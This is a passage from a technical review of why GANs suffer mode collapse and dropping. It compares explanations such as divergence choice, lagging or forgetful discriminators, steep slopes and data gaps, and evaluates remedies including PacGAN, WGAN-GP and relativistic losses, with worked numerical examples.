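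### A loss that tolerates missing modes

The two directions of the KL divergence penalize different errors. Suppose the data consist of two equally common clusters, A and B. A generator that makes only A has an infinite forward KL, KL(p_data‖p_G), but its reverse KL, KL(p_G‖p_data), is only log 2, about 0.69. If a generator covers both clusters but occasionally makes something never found in the data, its reverse KL is infinite. A generator that can't fit everything therefore does better on the reverse KL by leaving out a cluster than by making unrealistic outputs. Goodfellow recalled that he and many others once explained GANs' sharp images this way, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is somewhat closer to the reverse KL.

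Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, connected the idea to the loss that people actually use. They proved that if the discriminator is optimal, the gradient of the non-saturating loss is the gradient of

KL(p_G‖p_data) − 2·JSD(p_G‖p_data).

They concluded that this loss penalizes dropping a mode very little. They also thought the minus sign looked like a fault, since it pushes the two distributions apart. But the two terms combine into 2·KL(M‖p_data), where M is the even mixture of p_data and p_G. This is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data, so full coverage still minimizes the loss. They were right that the penalty is small. A generator that drops a cluster containing 10% of the data and is otherwise perfect has a loss only 0.033 above the minimum.

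Goodfellow gave two reasons to doubt that the choice of divergence causes mode collapse. First, GANs trained to minimise the forward KL, which penalises missing modes most heavily, still generate only a few modes. Second, minimising the reverse KL favours dropping modes only when the generator can't represent them all, yet GANs often generate fewer modes than they could represent. He attributed mode collapse to a defect in the training procedure instead.

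His evidence about the forward KL is a set of sample images, and he doesn't count modes. But the point-mass argument gives a reason to expect his finding. A divergence describes the generator's loss only after the discriminator has adjusted. While the discriminator is fixed, the generator's best response is the same for all these losses.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, questioned whether GAN training amounts to gradient descent on a divergence. They put the real data on one line and the generator's outputs on a parallel line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2 however close the lines are, so gradient descent on it would never move the generator. Yet a GAN with the non-saturating loss moved its line onto the data. The fit was weaker in higher dimensions, and gradient penalties helped there. One of these penalties was designed for Wasserstein GANs,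 but its benefit doesn't depend on the Wasserstein distance.

More recent evidence shows that the loss affects coverage. In the 2025 Stacked MNIST tests by Huang and colleagues, a GAN with a relativistic loss covered more digit combinations than one with the original loss and the same gradient penalties. But the relativistic loss changes the discriminator's training as well as the generator's, so we can't attribute the improvement to the divergence. A cleaner test would change only the generator's loss, to one that penalizes omissions more heavily. That should restore the missing modes if the divergence is the cause, but make little difference if the generator is responding to an outdated discriminator.

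### A discriminator that separates everything

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at log 2 in the parallel-line experiment because a discriminator can separate the two lines perfectly. Arjovsky and Bottou argued that this is also normal for images. A generator that takes 100 random numbers as input can only produce images on a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions, while even a small colour image has thousands. Real images probably lie on a thin surface too. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable area, so some discriminator gives 1 to practically every real image and 0 to practically every generated one. Its output is also constant around nearly all of these images, so the generator gets no gradient.

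To test this, they trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, and its error fell quickly to zero even when the generated images were very good. After 4,000 steps, the gradient of the original generator loss had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude. The gradient of the non-saturating loss grew and became noisier, and following it made the images worse.

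The two losses behave so differently because they scale the slope of the discriminator's logit differently. For an output with score D, the gradient of the original loss, log(1 − D), is the slope times −D, and the gradient of the non-saturating loss, −log D, is the slope times −(1 − D). At a score of 0.001, the original gradient is only a thousandth the size of the slope, while the non-saturating gradient is nearly the full size and includes nearly all of any error in the slope. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that the non-saturating update has infinite variance if the errors in the discriminator and in its slope are independent random noise, though they acknowledged that this assumption is too strong.

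Goodfellow advised changing the loss rather than weakening the discriminator. Synthetic experiments by Fedus and colleagues partly support this. With the non-saturating loss, five discriminator steps per generator step didn't make the gradient vanish, but 100 steps gave a worse fit than one, five or ten. The point-mass argument can't explain the worse fit, because a discriminator that keeps up better should reduce collapse. Varying the number of discriminator steps therefore helps to tell the two causes apart, since more steps should help if the discriminator lags behind and hurt if it is already too accurate.

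A generator with no gradient stops where it is, so this mechanism explains why a missing mode doesn't return better than why it disappeared. It can also work when the distributions overlap. In a constructed example, half of the data follow N(−5, 1) and half follow N(5, 1), while the generator produces only N(−5, 1). The logit of the optimal discriminator is

log(1 + exp(10x)) − log 2.

The discriminator scores the missing cluster at almost exactly 1. But at x = −5, in the middle of the generator's outputs, the logit's slope is about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Fewer than one output in a million lies to the right of 0, where the slope is steep. So the generator stays on the left-hand cluster, although its best response is far to the right. If the clusters are centred at −1 and 1 instead, the slope at −1 is 0.24, enough to push the generator towards the missing cluster.

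Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explained more generally in *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs* that the optimal score at a point depends only on the two densities there, so its slope need not contain any information about data elsewhere. In the delta-function argument, the best output is the point with the highest score anywhere, but gradient training can only move outputs uphill from where they already are. A real discriminator is usually smoother than the optimal one, which may be one reason generators find distant clusters at all.

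### A discriminator that is too small

Suppose that a critic can only be a straight line, f(x) = wx. It can then compare only the averages of the real and generated data. If the data are −1 and 1 in equal parts, this critic can't distinguish them from the output of a generator that always produces 0. A more flexible critic forces the generator to produce more distinct outputs. If the data follow a standard Gaussian and the critic can be any polynomial up to degree 5, the generator needs only three outputs to match the data, 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. In general, k well-chosen outputs are enough against polynomials up to degree 2k − 1, which have 2k coefficients.

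Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Take m random examples from the data distribution, and let the generator produce only these, all equally often. If the discriminator has p parameters and

m ≥ c·p·Δ²·log(L·L_φ·p/ε)/ε²,

then, with high probability, no setting of those parameters gives the discriminator an advantage greater than ε over answering 1/2 to everything. Here c is a constant and Δ is the largest size of the payoff from a single score. L and L_φ limit how fast the score changes with the parameters and the payoff with the score. Apart from constants and the logarithm, about p/ε² different outputs are enough.

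The proof starts with a single fixed discriminator, whose average score on m random examples is close to its average on the whole distribution. The probability that the two averages differ by more than ε falls exponentially with mε². There are infinitely many possible discriminators, but networks with nearly equal parameters give nearly equal scores, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The size of the grid grows roughly exponentially with p, the number of parameters. Once m is well above p/ε², it is unlikely that any discriminator in the grid has averages that differ by more than ε. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

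Such a generator can also be nearly at equilibrium. Arora and colleagues proved this for generators that can approximate any point mass. If roughly p/ε² of these generators are mixed equally and paired with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, neither side can gain more than ε by changing. In the earlier example with three outputs, the discriminator's reaction drove the generator away from every point mass. A small discriminator may not react this way to a generator with limited variety.

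With a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, more than most training sets contain. Fewer may be enough, since the theorem only gives a number that always works. But even a small network can learn to reject a single image, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to explain a generator that always produces the same image of a 7.

In the Stacked MNIST experiments by Metz and colleagues, discriminator size explained only part of the mode dropping. Doubling the size of the smaller discriminator greatly increased the number of combinations the generator produced, but so did ten unrolling steps at the original size. The small discriminator could therefore support many more modes when the generator trained against an up-to-date version of it.

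Enlarging the discriminator helps it tell distributions apart but can make its measurements on a finite sample less reliable. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a Wasserstein-type critic can tell any two distributions apart if weighted sums of its possible score functions can approximate every bounded continuous function. But its measurements on a finite sample are guaranteed to carry over to the full distribution only if the set of possible functions is small enough. Biau, Sangnier and Tanielian (2021) found the same tradeoff in *Some Theoretical Insights into Wasserstein GANs*. A limited critic may measure a distance of zero between different distributions, but a smaller network's measurements settle faster as the sample grows. BigGAN's discriminator had the opposite problem to a limited critic, because it had memorised its training photographs.

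### A discriminator that forgets

A neural network that learns one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) applies this idea to the discriminator, whose task changes whenever the generator does. On a ring of eight Gaussians, the discriminator learns to reject the region where the generator makes too many outputs, and the generator moves to another cluster. Later training overwrites what the discriminator learned about the first region, so the generator can return there.

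Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that the discriminator forgets more when successive generator distributions differ more. Mode collapse and forgetting can therefore reinforce each other, since a generator that jumps between clusters gives the discriminator a very different task each time. They also found that in GANs that reached a good equilibrium, real examples sat on wide peaks of the discriminator's score. Forgetting prevents these peaks from forming, so the generator has no stable point to converge to.

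On the ring, this cycle looks just like the one in the point-mass argument, which doesn't require any forgetting. Once the generator has stopped making A, the optimal discriminator should score A close to 1, because all the samples there are now real. The two explanations differ for unrealistic outputs. Suppose the generator once drew badly distorted 7s and the discriminator learned to reject them. A discriminator with a perfect memory would keep their score low. If the score rises again after the generator stops making them, the discriminator has forgotten. One could test for this by saving generated images throughout training and regularly scoring them with the current discriminator.

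Training the discriminator on old generated images is a less informative test of whether forgetting does harm, because it prevents forgetting but also turns the training into a form of fictitious play. A penalty on changes to important weights separates the two effects better, since the discriminator never sees the old images again. Aung and colleagues found that such a penalty improved the FID of an ordinary DCGAN. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* also reports better results from countering forgetting, with little extra computation. Both findings suggest that forgetting does harm, but we can't tell from FID how much of the improvement is in diversity, and the penalty may also help by slowing the discriminator's changes.

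### Steep slopes around training examples

A discriminator can also overfit the examples it has seen. Thanh-Tung and colleagues found that its score can rise very steeply between a generated output and a nearby real example.

Tao and Wang (2019), in *Alleviation of Gradient Exploding in GANs*, argued that the problem makes itself worse. A steep slope next to one real example pulls many generated outputs towards that example. With more fakes to reject there, the discriminator widens the difference in scores, which makes the slope even steeper. They trained GANs on a finite sample from a single Gaussian and found that the outputs were less evenly spread after 200,000 steps than after 100,000, even with either of two gradient penalties.

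They countered this by labelling some of the lowest-scoring generated outputs as real when training the discriminator. On eight Gaussian clusters, a generator trained this way covered three clusters at first and gradually reached the others. This fits their explanation, but the relabelling also weakens the discriminator in general, so the recovery doesn't prove that steep slopes caused the generator to miss clusters.

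If steep slopes trap the generator, its repeated outputs should resemble particular training images. The point-mass argument doesn't require this resemblance, because the highest score may lie anywhere. Arora and Zhang trained a DCGAN on faces and found that the training images closest to the repeated faces looked different from them, which counts against such a trap in that model.

Large gradients can also make the generator's output move. In *Addressing GAN Training Instabilities via Tunable Classification Losses*, Welfert, Kurri and colleagues (2023) attributed oscillation around a mode to large gradients, which make the generator overshoot. Smaller generator steps should reduce this movement back and forth across one cluster, which is different from movement between clusters.

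Welfert and colleagues reduced the discriminator's confidence by changing its loss. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, the slope of their loss has size p^(−1/α), where α is adjustable. At p = 0.01 the slope is 100 for the usual logarithmic loss (α = 1) and 10 for α = 2, so raising α gives confident mistakes less influence on training. On a ring of Gaussians, tuning α separately for each network reduced vanishing gradients, exploding gradients and mode collapse.

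Experiments with gradient penalties suggest that slopes explain some missing modes but not all. Fedus and colleagues saw severe collapse in some image GANs trained without a penalty. With each of two penalties, they still saw collapse, but on only one of three datasets. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a gradient penalty let the generator reach nearly all of a ring, but the generator still crowded its outputs into parts of the ring. A penalty also damps oscillation, so the wider reach may not come from removing traps.

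### Gaps in the data

A standard generator is a continuous function, and Gaussian noise has no gaps. If the generator makes outputs in two separate clusters, some noise values in between must produce outputs in neither. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Singh and Elgammal, 2018) and *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian and colleagues, 2020) developed this argument.

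The steeper the generator can be, the fewer outputs have to fall in the gap between clusters. In a constructed example, the noise is a single standard Gaussian number, the gap between clusters A and B is 8 wide, and the output changes by at most 20 per unit of noise. At its steepest, the generator crosses the gap over an interval of noise 0.4 wide. If that interval is in the middle of the noise distribution, each cluster gets 42% of the outputs and the gap gets 16%. If it runs from 1.8 to 2.2, the gap gets 2.2%, but B gets only 1.4%. The generator has to drop a cluster to avoid unrealistic outputs completely.

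Whether dropping B pays off depends on the loss. Suppose that A and B each make up half of the data, except for one example in a million that lies in the gap, and that the discriminator is optimal. Counting only the share of outputs in each region, we get:

| Generator | Original loss | Non-saturating loss, as 2·KL(M‖p_data) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers A and B, with 16% in the gap | −1.27 | 1.64 |
| Makes only A | −0.95 | 0.26 |

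The original loss favours covering both clusters, and the non-saturating loss favours dropping one. The small penalty for omitting modes therefore matters more when the generator can't match the data exactly, though Goodfellow considered it an insufficient explanation by itself. A steeper generator would put fewer outputs in the gap and gain less by dropping B.

Recent experiments show that gaps between clusters don't force a generator to drop any. With a gradient penalty, the GANs that Lin and colleagues trained in 2026 covered every separate Gaussian cluster, and Huang and colleagues' relativistic GAN covered all 1,000 combinations in Stacked MNIST. But a continuous generator that covers separate clusters must also produce some outputs between them. The tests in *VEEGAN* fit this trade-off between coverage and stray points. The plain GAN covered a single cluster with almost no stray points,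 while the unrolled GAN reached nearly all eight but left most of its points outside them. Continuity alone, however, would not make a well-trained generator scatter its points so widely.

A generator can jump across a gap if part of its input is discrete, such as a class label or a random choice among several networks. Arora and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of five DCGAN generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10. It had an Inception score of 7.72, against 7.16 for an ordinary DCGAN and 7.34 for a single DCGAN about five times as large. This suggests that the improvement wasn't only due to size, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of several generators from that of several discriminators. Some of the generators also tended to collapse during training and their weights shrank, so Arora and colleagues added an entropy term to keep the weights more even.

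A more specific test would be to give a single generator a discrete input and leave the discriminator unchanged. If gaps are the cause, the missing clusters should return. The point-mass argument gives no reason to expect this, because the highest-scoring output would still be best for every input value.

### Moving and fixed collapse

The causes differ in whether the missing modes should change during training, and in what should bring them back:

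| Cause | Expected course | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Generator follows an outdated discriminator (point mass) | Moves between modes | More discriminator steps, up to a point |
| Discriminator forgets | Moves, and may return to unrealistic outputs | A penalty on changes to important weights |
| Large gradients make the generator overshoot | Moves around a mode | Smaller generator steps |
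| Steep slopes trap outputs | Stays near particular training examples | Flatter slopes |
| Loss makes omissions cheap | Stays | A loss that punishes omissions |
| No gradient leads to the missing mode | Stays | A smoother discriminator |
| Discriminator is too small | Stays, or drifts among states it can't tell apart | A larger discriminator |
| Data contain gaps | Stays | A discrete input to the generator |

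Yang uses "mode collapse" only for a generator that puts a positive share of its probability on a single point, and calls failing to cover some modes "mode dropping". Among the causes of a fixed gap, only trapping by steep slopes leads naturally to repeated copies of one output. The others mainly explain mode dropping, and a generator can drop some modes and still produce varied outputs from the rest.

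Several causes can act together. A small discriminator may forget more because new training has to reuse the same few weights. A moving collapse can also become a fixed one. Suppose the generator drops one of two distant clusters because the discriminator lags. If the discriminator then becomes optimal, its score may be almost flat around the remaining cluster, as in the example with clusters at −5 and 5, so the generator would get almost no gradient to move it back toward the dropped cluster.

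A larger or better-trained discriminator lags less behind the generator and detects more missing modes, but it is also more likely to memorise examples and to give the generator gradients that are too weak or too steep. A change that fixes collapse in one GAN can therefore cause it in another. Santurkar and colleagues trained several GANs on the same photographs and found that the dominant classes changed over time in some but stayed the same throughout in BEGAN, so the data alone don't determine whether they change.

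## Which remedies change the best response, and which only keep the generator away from it?

If a remedy leaves the generator's loss against a fixed discriminator as an average of one number per output, a point mass at the highest-scoring output is still a best response. Such a remedy can only work by keeping the generator from reaching that point mass. Averaging weights and penalising the discriminator's slope both leave the loss in this form. An entropy bonus changes the form, and so does unrolling, because the simulated discriminator reacts to the generator.

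One-sided label smoothing doesn't change which output is best. Salimans and colleagues trained the discriminator to score real examples at a number such as 0.9 instead of 1. With a target of 0.9, the optimal discriminator gives every output 0.9 times its usual score, so the ranking stays the same.

### Showing the discriminator several outputs at once

Suppose that the discriminator scores pairs of examples, which are either both real or both generated. The generator's loss is then the sum over all pairs of

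p_G(x) · p_G(x′) · log(1 − D(x, x′)).

This is quadratic in p_G, so the argument about corners of a triangle no longer applies. A generator that makes only x produces only the pair (x, x), and the discriminator can give that pair a low score without lowering the scores of other pairs that contain x.

In a constructed example with three possible outputs, the discriminator gives 0.2 to any pair of identical outputs and 0.6 to any pair of different ones. A generator that always produces the same output has a loss of log 0.8, or −0.223. A generator that produces all three outputs equally often makes identical pairs a third of the time, so its loss is −0.685. No other generator has a lower loss, so producing all three equally often is the best response to this discriminator.

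But the discriminator has to give low scores to identical pairs that the generator hasn't yet produced. If the three outputs are equally common in the data and the generator makes only A, the optimal discriminator scores the pair (A, A) at 0.1 and every other pair at 1, including (B, B). A point mass on B is then a best response again, tied with every mixture of B and C. To prevent this, the discriminator must learn that identical pairs in general are likely to be generated, which is easy to learn for photographs because two real ones are almost never identical.

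Minibatch discrimination, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes the rule easier to learn by measuring how close the examples in a batch are to each other. It adds a layer to the discriminator that works as follows:

1. For each example x_i in the batch, take the list of features f(x_i) from an intermediate layer.
2. Multiply it by a learned array of weights to get a matrix M_i with B rows.
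3. For each row b and each pair of examples, compute the closeness exp(−‖M_{i,b} − M_{j,b}‖₁), where the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences between the two rows.
4. For each example, add up its closeness to all the examples in the batch, separately for each row. This gives B numbers.
5. Append these numbers to f(x_i) and pass the result to the next layer.

The layer processes real and generated batches separately. The discriminator still gives each example its own score, but can use the rest of the batch as extra information. In a batch of 64 outputs, each of the B numbers the layer computes for an example is 64 if the outputs are all identical, and close to 1 if they are far apart in the measured features. The closeness function has a sharp peak at zero distance, so the push that separates two outputs doesn't fade as they approach each other, though it can't separate outputs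 that are exactly identical.

Salimans and colleagues found that the method quickly produced good-looking images. Human judges could tell its handwritten digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This is evidence about image quality, and they did not count modes. They also suggested that batch normalisation, which rescales a network's features using statistics from the whole batch, had helped earlier GANs because it also lets the discriminator's score for one example depend on the others.

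StyleGAN uses a simpler version called minibatch standard deviation, which gives the discriminator a measure of how much the features vary across the batch. According to figures that Huang and colleagues cite, it raised the number of Stacked MNIST combinations from 857 to 881 in a small GAN but hardly improved their frequencies.

*PacGAN* joins several examples, all real or all generated, into one input, and the discriminator gives the group a single score. This requires a larger first layer but no special layer. The paper's theory explains why packing should work against missing modes in particular. An ideal discriminator could measure the total variation distance between the data distribution and the generator's distribution, and packing replaces this with the distance between the distributions of groups of examples.

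In a constructed example, the data are ten equally common digits. One generator omits two digits and makes the other eight equally often. Another makes all ten, but five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. Their distances from the data are:

| Examples per group | Two digits missing | All digits, unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

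With single examples, the two generators are equally far from the data. In groups of four, the missing digits are much easier to detect, because 59% of real groups contain at least one of the two digits that the first generator never makes. *PacGAN* derives bounds that extend this result to other distributions. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the method covers 992 of the 1,000 Stacked MNIST combinations, while a DCGAN covers 99.

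Packing doesn't remove the generator's indifference at the solution, where the discriminator answers 1/2 to every group.

Feature matching, also from Salimans and colleagues, changes the generator's loss more directly. It replaces the discriminator's score with the squared difference between the average features of the real data and those of the generator's outputs, measured at an intermediate layer of the discriminator.

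Whether a single output can match these averages depends on the features. Suppose the data are −1 and 1 in equal parts. If the only feature is x, a generator that always outputs 0 matches the average. If x² is also a feature, any single output has a loss of at least 0.75, while an even mixture of −1 and 1 has a loss of zero. Salimans and colleagues reported that feature matching worked in cases where ordinary GAN training was unstable, but the digits it produced looked worse than those made with minibatch discrimination.

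### Rewarding variety in the generator's loss

Another way to change the best response is to add a term to the generator's loss that penalises constant output. *VEEGAN* trains an extra network to recover the noise z from the output G(z), and adds the recovery error to the generator's loss. If the generator makes the same image for every z, the extra network can't recover z from the image, so the error stays high.

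Such a term alone doesn't rule out collapse, because a generator could make nearly the same image every time and encode z in invisible differences between pixels, which the extra network would learn to amplify. *VEEGAN* makes this harder by also comparing pairs of images and noise vectors, so the extra network has to turn real images into plausible noise too. But the improvement on Stacked MNIST was small, with 150 combinations listed for *VEEGAN* in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

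The pairing regulariser that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026 turns the recovery of z into a multiple-choice question. An extra network sees a generated image and all B noise vectors in the batch, and has to pick the one that produced the image. For image i, it gives each noise vector j a similarity score ℓ_ij, and the loss is the average over the batch of

−log [exp(ℓ_ii) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_ij)].

The generator and the extra network both train to lower this loss. With a batch of 64 and a constant generator, the best guess gives each noise vector a probability of 1/64, and the loss is log 64, about 4.16. If the generator makes three distinct images equally often, the network can rule out about two thirds of the noise vectors each time, which lowers the loss by about log 3, the entropy of three equally common outputs. The term therefore works much like an entropy bonus, but doesn't require computing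 p_G(x). It is also bounded, since the loss can't go below zero.

Lin and colleagues tested the regulariser on the ring and the separate Gaussian clusters where a gradient penalty had left the outputs crowded together:

| Training | Ring: recall | Ring: coverage | Clusters: recall | Clusters: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.754 | 0.336 | 0.184 | 0.083 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.283 |
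| With pairing | 0.962 | 0.851 | 0.494 | 0.483 |
| With both | 0.944 | 0.841 | 0.957 | 0.861 |

With pairing alone, the generator spread out within the clusters it had found but still left one uncovered. This is expected from the loss, because once the outputs are different enough to identify, the generator gains nothing more by reaching a new cluster. The gradient penalty helped it reach the missing cluster, so the two remedies worked much better together than apart.

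On photographs, the effect of pairing depends on whether training uses data augmentation, which shows the discriminator altered copies of the images to keep it from overfitting. Without augmentation, pairing raised the coverage of a StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10 from 0.637 to 0.731 and left recall almost unchanged. With augmentation, coverage was already 0.780, and pairing raised it only to 0.784. Lin and colleagues argue that augmentation masks the underlying problem. Another reading is that most of the loss of variety without augmentation came from the discriminator overfitting.

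A cruder term rewards the generator for putting its outputs far apart. In the same tests without augmentation, a method of this kind reduced coverage to 0.46 and recall from 0.425 to 0.276. One possible reason is that a generator can maximise the average distance between its outputs by making only two of them. For example, if outputs must lie between 0 and 1, the average distance between two of them is 1/3 when they are evenly spread, but 1/2 when half are at 0 and half at 1.

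### Keeping the Wasserstein critic close to its optimum

In a Wasserstein GAN, the generator's best response to a fixed critic is still a single point, so protection against collapse must come from updating the critic often. Arjovsky and colleagues trained the critic for five steps per generator step. With the original GAN loss, training the discriminator this thoroughly can leave the generator without a gradient. A Wasserstein critic avoids this because its slope doesn't flatten out when it separates real from generated data perfectly.

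This requires limiting the critic's slope, and there are three common ways to do it. The first is weight clipping, which resets any weight outside a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, to the nearest end of the range after each step. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. A wide range makes the critic slow to reach its optimum, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish in a deep network.

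*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports a further problem with clipping. Clipped critics trained to their optimum against a fixed generated distribution learned only very simple functions that ignored the finer structure of the data. Most of their weights had moved to the two ends of the allowed range.

They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, and the method became known as WGAN-GP. It adds

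λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

to the critic's loss, where ‖∇f(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the critic at x̂, and λ is 10 in all their experiments. Each x̂ is a random point on a straight line between a real example and a generated one. They chose these lines because the optimal critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the line between any two points that the optimal transport plan connects. The lines in the penalty join random pairs instead, so this is only an approximation.

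Gulrajani and colleagues tested WGAN-GP on 200 randomly chosen network designs, using small ImageNet pictures. With WGAN-GP, 189 designs reached an Inception score above 5, compared with 42 for the original GAN loss. They cautioned that they had chosen the range of designs to show where the method succeeds. When both losses worked, the images were about equally good, so the main benefit was reliability. In a second test on bedroom images, WGAN-GP was the only one of four methods that trained every design with the same settings. With each of the others, some designs were unstable or suffered mode collapse.

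The third method, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch its input. If the activation functions between the layers have slopes of at most 1, the slope of the whole network is also at most 1. Unlike a penalty at sampled points, this limit holds everywhere, but it can be stricter than necessary. Suppose one layer triples the horizontal direction and leaves the vertical unchanged, and the next triples the vertical and leaves the horizontal unchanged. After normalisation, the two layers together have a slope of only 1/3.

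Lin and colleagues count spectral normalisation among the methods that have greatly reduced mode dropping, but it does not guarantee stable training. BigGAN's training still collapsed when Brock and colleagues limited the singular values of its weights.

### Does an optimal critic make collapse impossible?

Arjovsky and colleagues concluded that training the critic to optimality prevents mode collapse, because collapse is a best response to a fixed discriminator. That reason supports only the weaker conclusion that the generator won't reach its best response if the critic returns to its optimum often enough.

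In the earlier example with two Gaussian clusters at −5 and 5, a generator that covers only the left-hand cluster gets almost no gradient from the original loss. But the optimal Wasserstein critic is f(x) = x, so every output gets a slope of 1 towards the missing cluster.

If the critic then stayed fixed, the generator would move all its outputs to the right indefinitely. If the critic instead returns to its optimum once the outputs have moved by 0.5, it pushes the leftmost 14% of them back towards the left-hand cluster, while the others continue to the right. With further updates, the outputs split between the clusters. In this example, updating the critic both recovers the missing mode and prevents a new collapse.

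An optimal critic can't always undo a collapse. Suppose the data is split equally between A at 0 and B at 1, and the generator produces a single output somewhere between them. Half of the output's probability has to move to each side, so the Wasserstein distance is 1/2 wherever the output lies, and moving it between A and B doesn't help. Splitting the output in two would reduce the distance, but a generator whose output doesn't depend on its noise can only move that single output.

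Actual critics also fall short of the optimum. Five steps may be too few, and, as Biau and colleagues showed, a critic of limited size measures only an approximation of the Wasserstein distance. The limit on the slope is another source of error. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that standard methods failed to enforce it in their experiments. They proposed a different way to compute the critic, based on optimal transport theory, and found that it accurately estimated both the optimal critic and the distance.

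Arjovsky and colleagues saw no evidence of mode collapse in their experiments, including one with a simple generator that lost significant variety under the original loss, but they judged this by looking at generated pictures of bedrooms. Later measurements are less favourable. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, WGAN-GP covers 959 of the 1,000 Stacked MNIST combinations, many more than a DCGAN. The Wasserstein GAN that Santurkar and colleagues tested also changed its dominant classes during training.

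### Comparing real and generated examples in pairs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed training the discriminator to judge whether a real example looks more realistic than a generated one. If s is the discriminator's score before the sigmoid, and σ is the sigmoid, the value of the game becomes

V = E[log σ(s(x) − s(G(z)))],

where x is a random real example. The discriminator raises V by increasing the difference between the two scores, and the generator lowers V by reducing or reversing it. This version is called the relativistic pairing loss.

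Real examples now appear in the generator's loss, but its best response is still a single point. When the discriminator is fixed, averaging over the real examples gives each possible output a fixed loss, which falls as the output's score rises. In a constructed example, half the data are A, with a score of 0, and half are B, with a score of 1. The generator's loss is −0.503 if it makes only A, −1.003 if it makes only B, and exactly halfway between if it makes both equally often, so its best response is to make only B.

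In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) studied the generator's loss after the discriminator responds, as a landscape over all possible positions of a finite set of outputs. They proved that the original loss has exponentially many bad basins, regions that the generator can't leave without first increasing its loss, and that these correspond to mode collapse. On synthetic data, they saw training end in one of the predicted basins. The relativistic pairing loss has no such basins.

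Huang and colleagues explain the difference by where the discriminator draws the boundary between real and generated data. With the original loss, it may need only one boundary to separate all the real data from all the generated data. The generator can then move every output just across that boundary, possibly to the same place. If the discriminator instead compares each generated example with a real one, it has to keep a boundary near every real example.

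A constructed example makes the basins visible and also raises a doubt. The data are A and B, and the generator has two outputs, which start at A. To cover the data, one of them has to travel to B through a region without any data. The table gives the generator's loss against the best possible discriminator at each stage:

| Position of the two outputs | Original loss | Relativistic, fixed pairs | Relativistic, all pairs |
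|---|---|---|---|
| Both at A | −0.955 | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One at A, one between A and B | −0.693 | −0.347 | −0.173 |
| One at A, one at B | −1.386 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

With the original loss, the generator is in a bad basin because its loss has to rise before it can reach B. In the third column, the discriminator always compares the first output with A and the second with B, so the second output can leave A without raising the loss. In the last column, the discriminator compares each output with both real examples, as it would over many batches with random pairs, and the loss again has to rise before the generator can reach B.

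The example assumes a discriminator that can score every point independently, which no real network can do, so it doesn't imply that the relativistic loss fails in practice. But it suggests that the absence of bad basins depends on fixed pairs, and that something else may contribute to the good results. One candidate is network size, since Sun and colleagues also found that, with relatively narrow networks, the relativistic loss did better than the original.

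Even without bad basins, gradient training may not reach the solution. Huang and colleagues proved that training with the relativistic loss alone fails to converge for some data, such as data concentrated near a single point. Training circles the solution as it does in the Dirac-GAN, and they use R1 and R2 to damp the circling.

### R3GAN

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built on this loss in 2025, uses none of the tricks that earlier GANs used to protect diversity, such as minibatch standard deviation. In the Stacked MNIST test described earlier, the relativistic loss covered more combinations than the original loss and matched their frequencies far better. The KL divergence from an even distribution was 0.078 with the relativistic loss and 0.927 with the original. The final network design reduced it to 0.029, compared with 0.28 for PacGAN and 0.42 for StyleGAN2, which missed 60 combinations.

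So a GAN can cover every mode that can be counted even though the generator's best response is still a single point. The result also suggests that a stable GAN doesn't need a discriminator that takes several outputs at once. The two kinds of remedy can conflict, because R1, R2 and the gradient penalty in WGAN-GP all treat the discriminator as a function of a single example. For this reason, Gulrajani and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both removed batch normalisation from the discriminator.

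On photographs, most of the improvement in quality came from newer network designs. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 on faces after a short training run. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and the new architecture lowered it further to 7.05. After full training, the new model had an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

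Recall, which bears more directly on diversity, also improved on earlier GANs:

| Dataset | R3GAN | Earlier GAN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.47 (StyleGAN-XL) |
| Faces at 256 × 256 | 0.49 | 0.43 (StyleGAN2) |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 0.59 | 0.48 (BigGAN-deep) |

Many diffusion models reach a recall of about 0.63 on the last of these datasets, so a gap remains. Since the loss and the architecture changed together, we can't tell how much of the gain is due to the loss.

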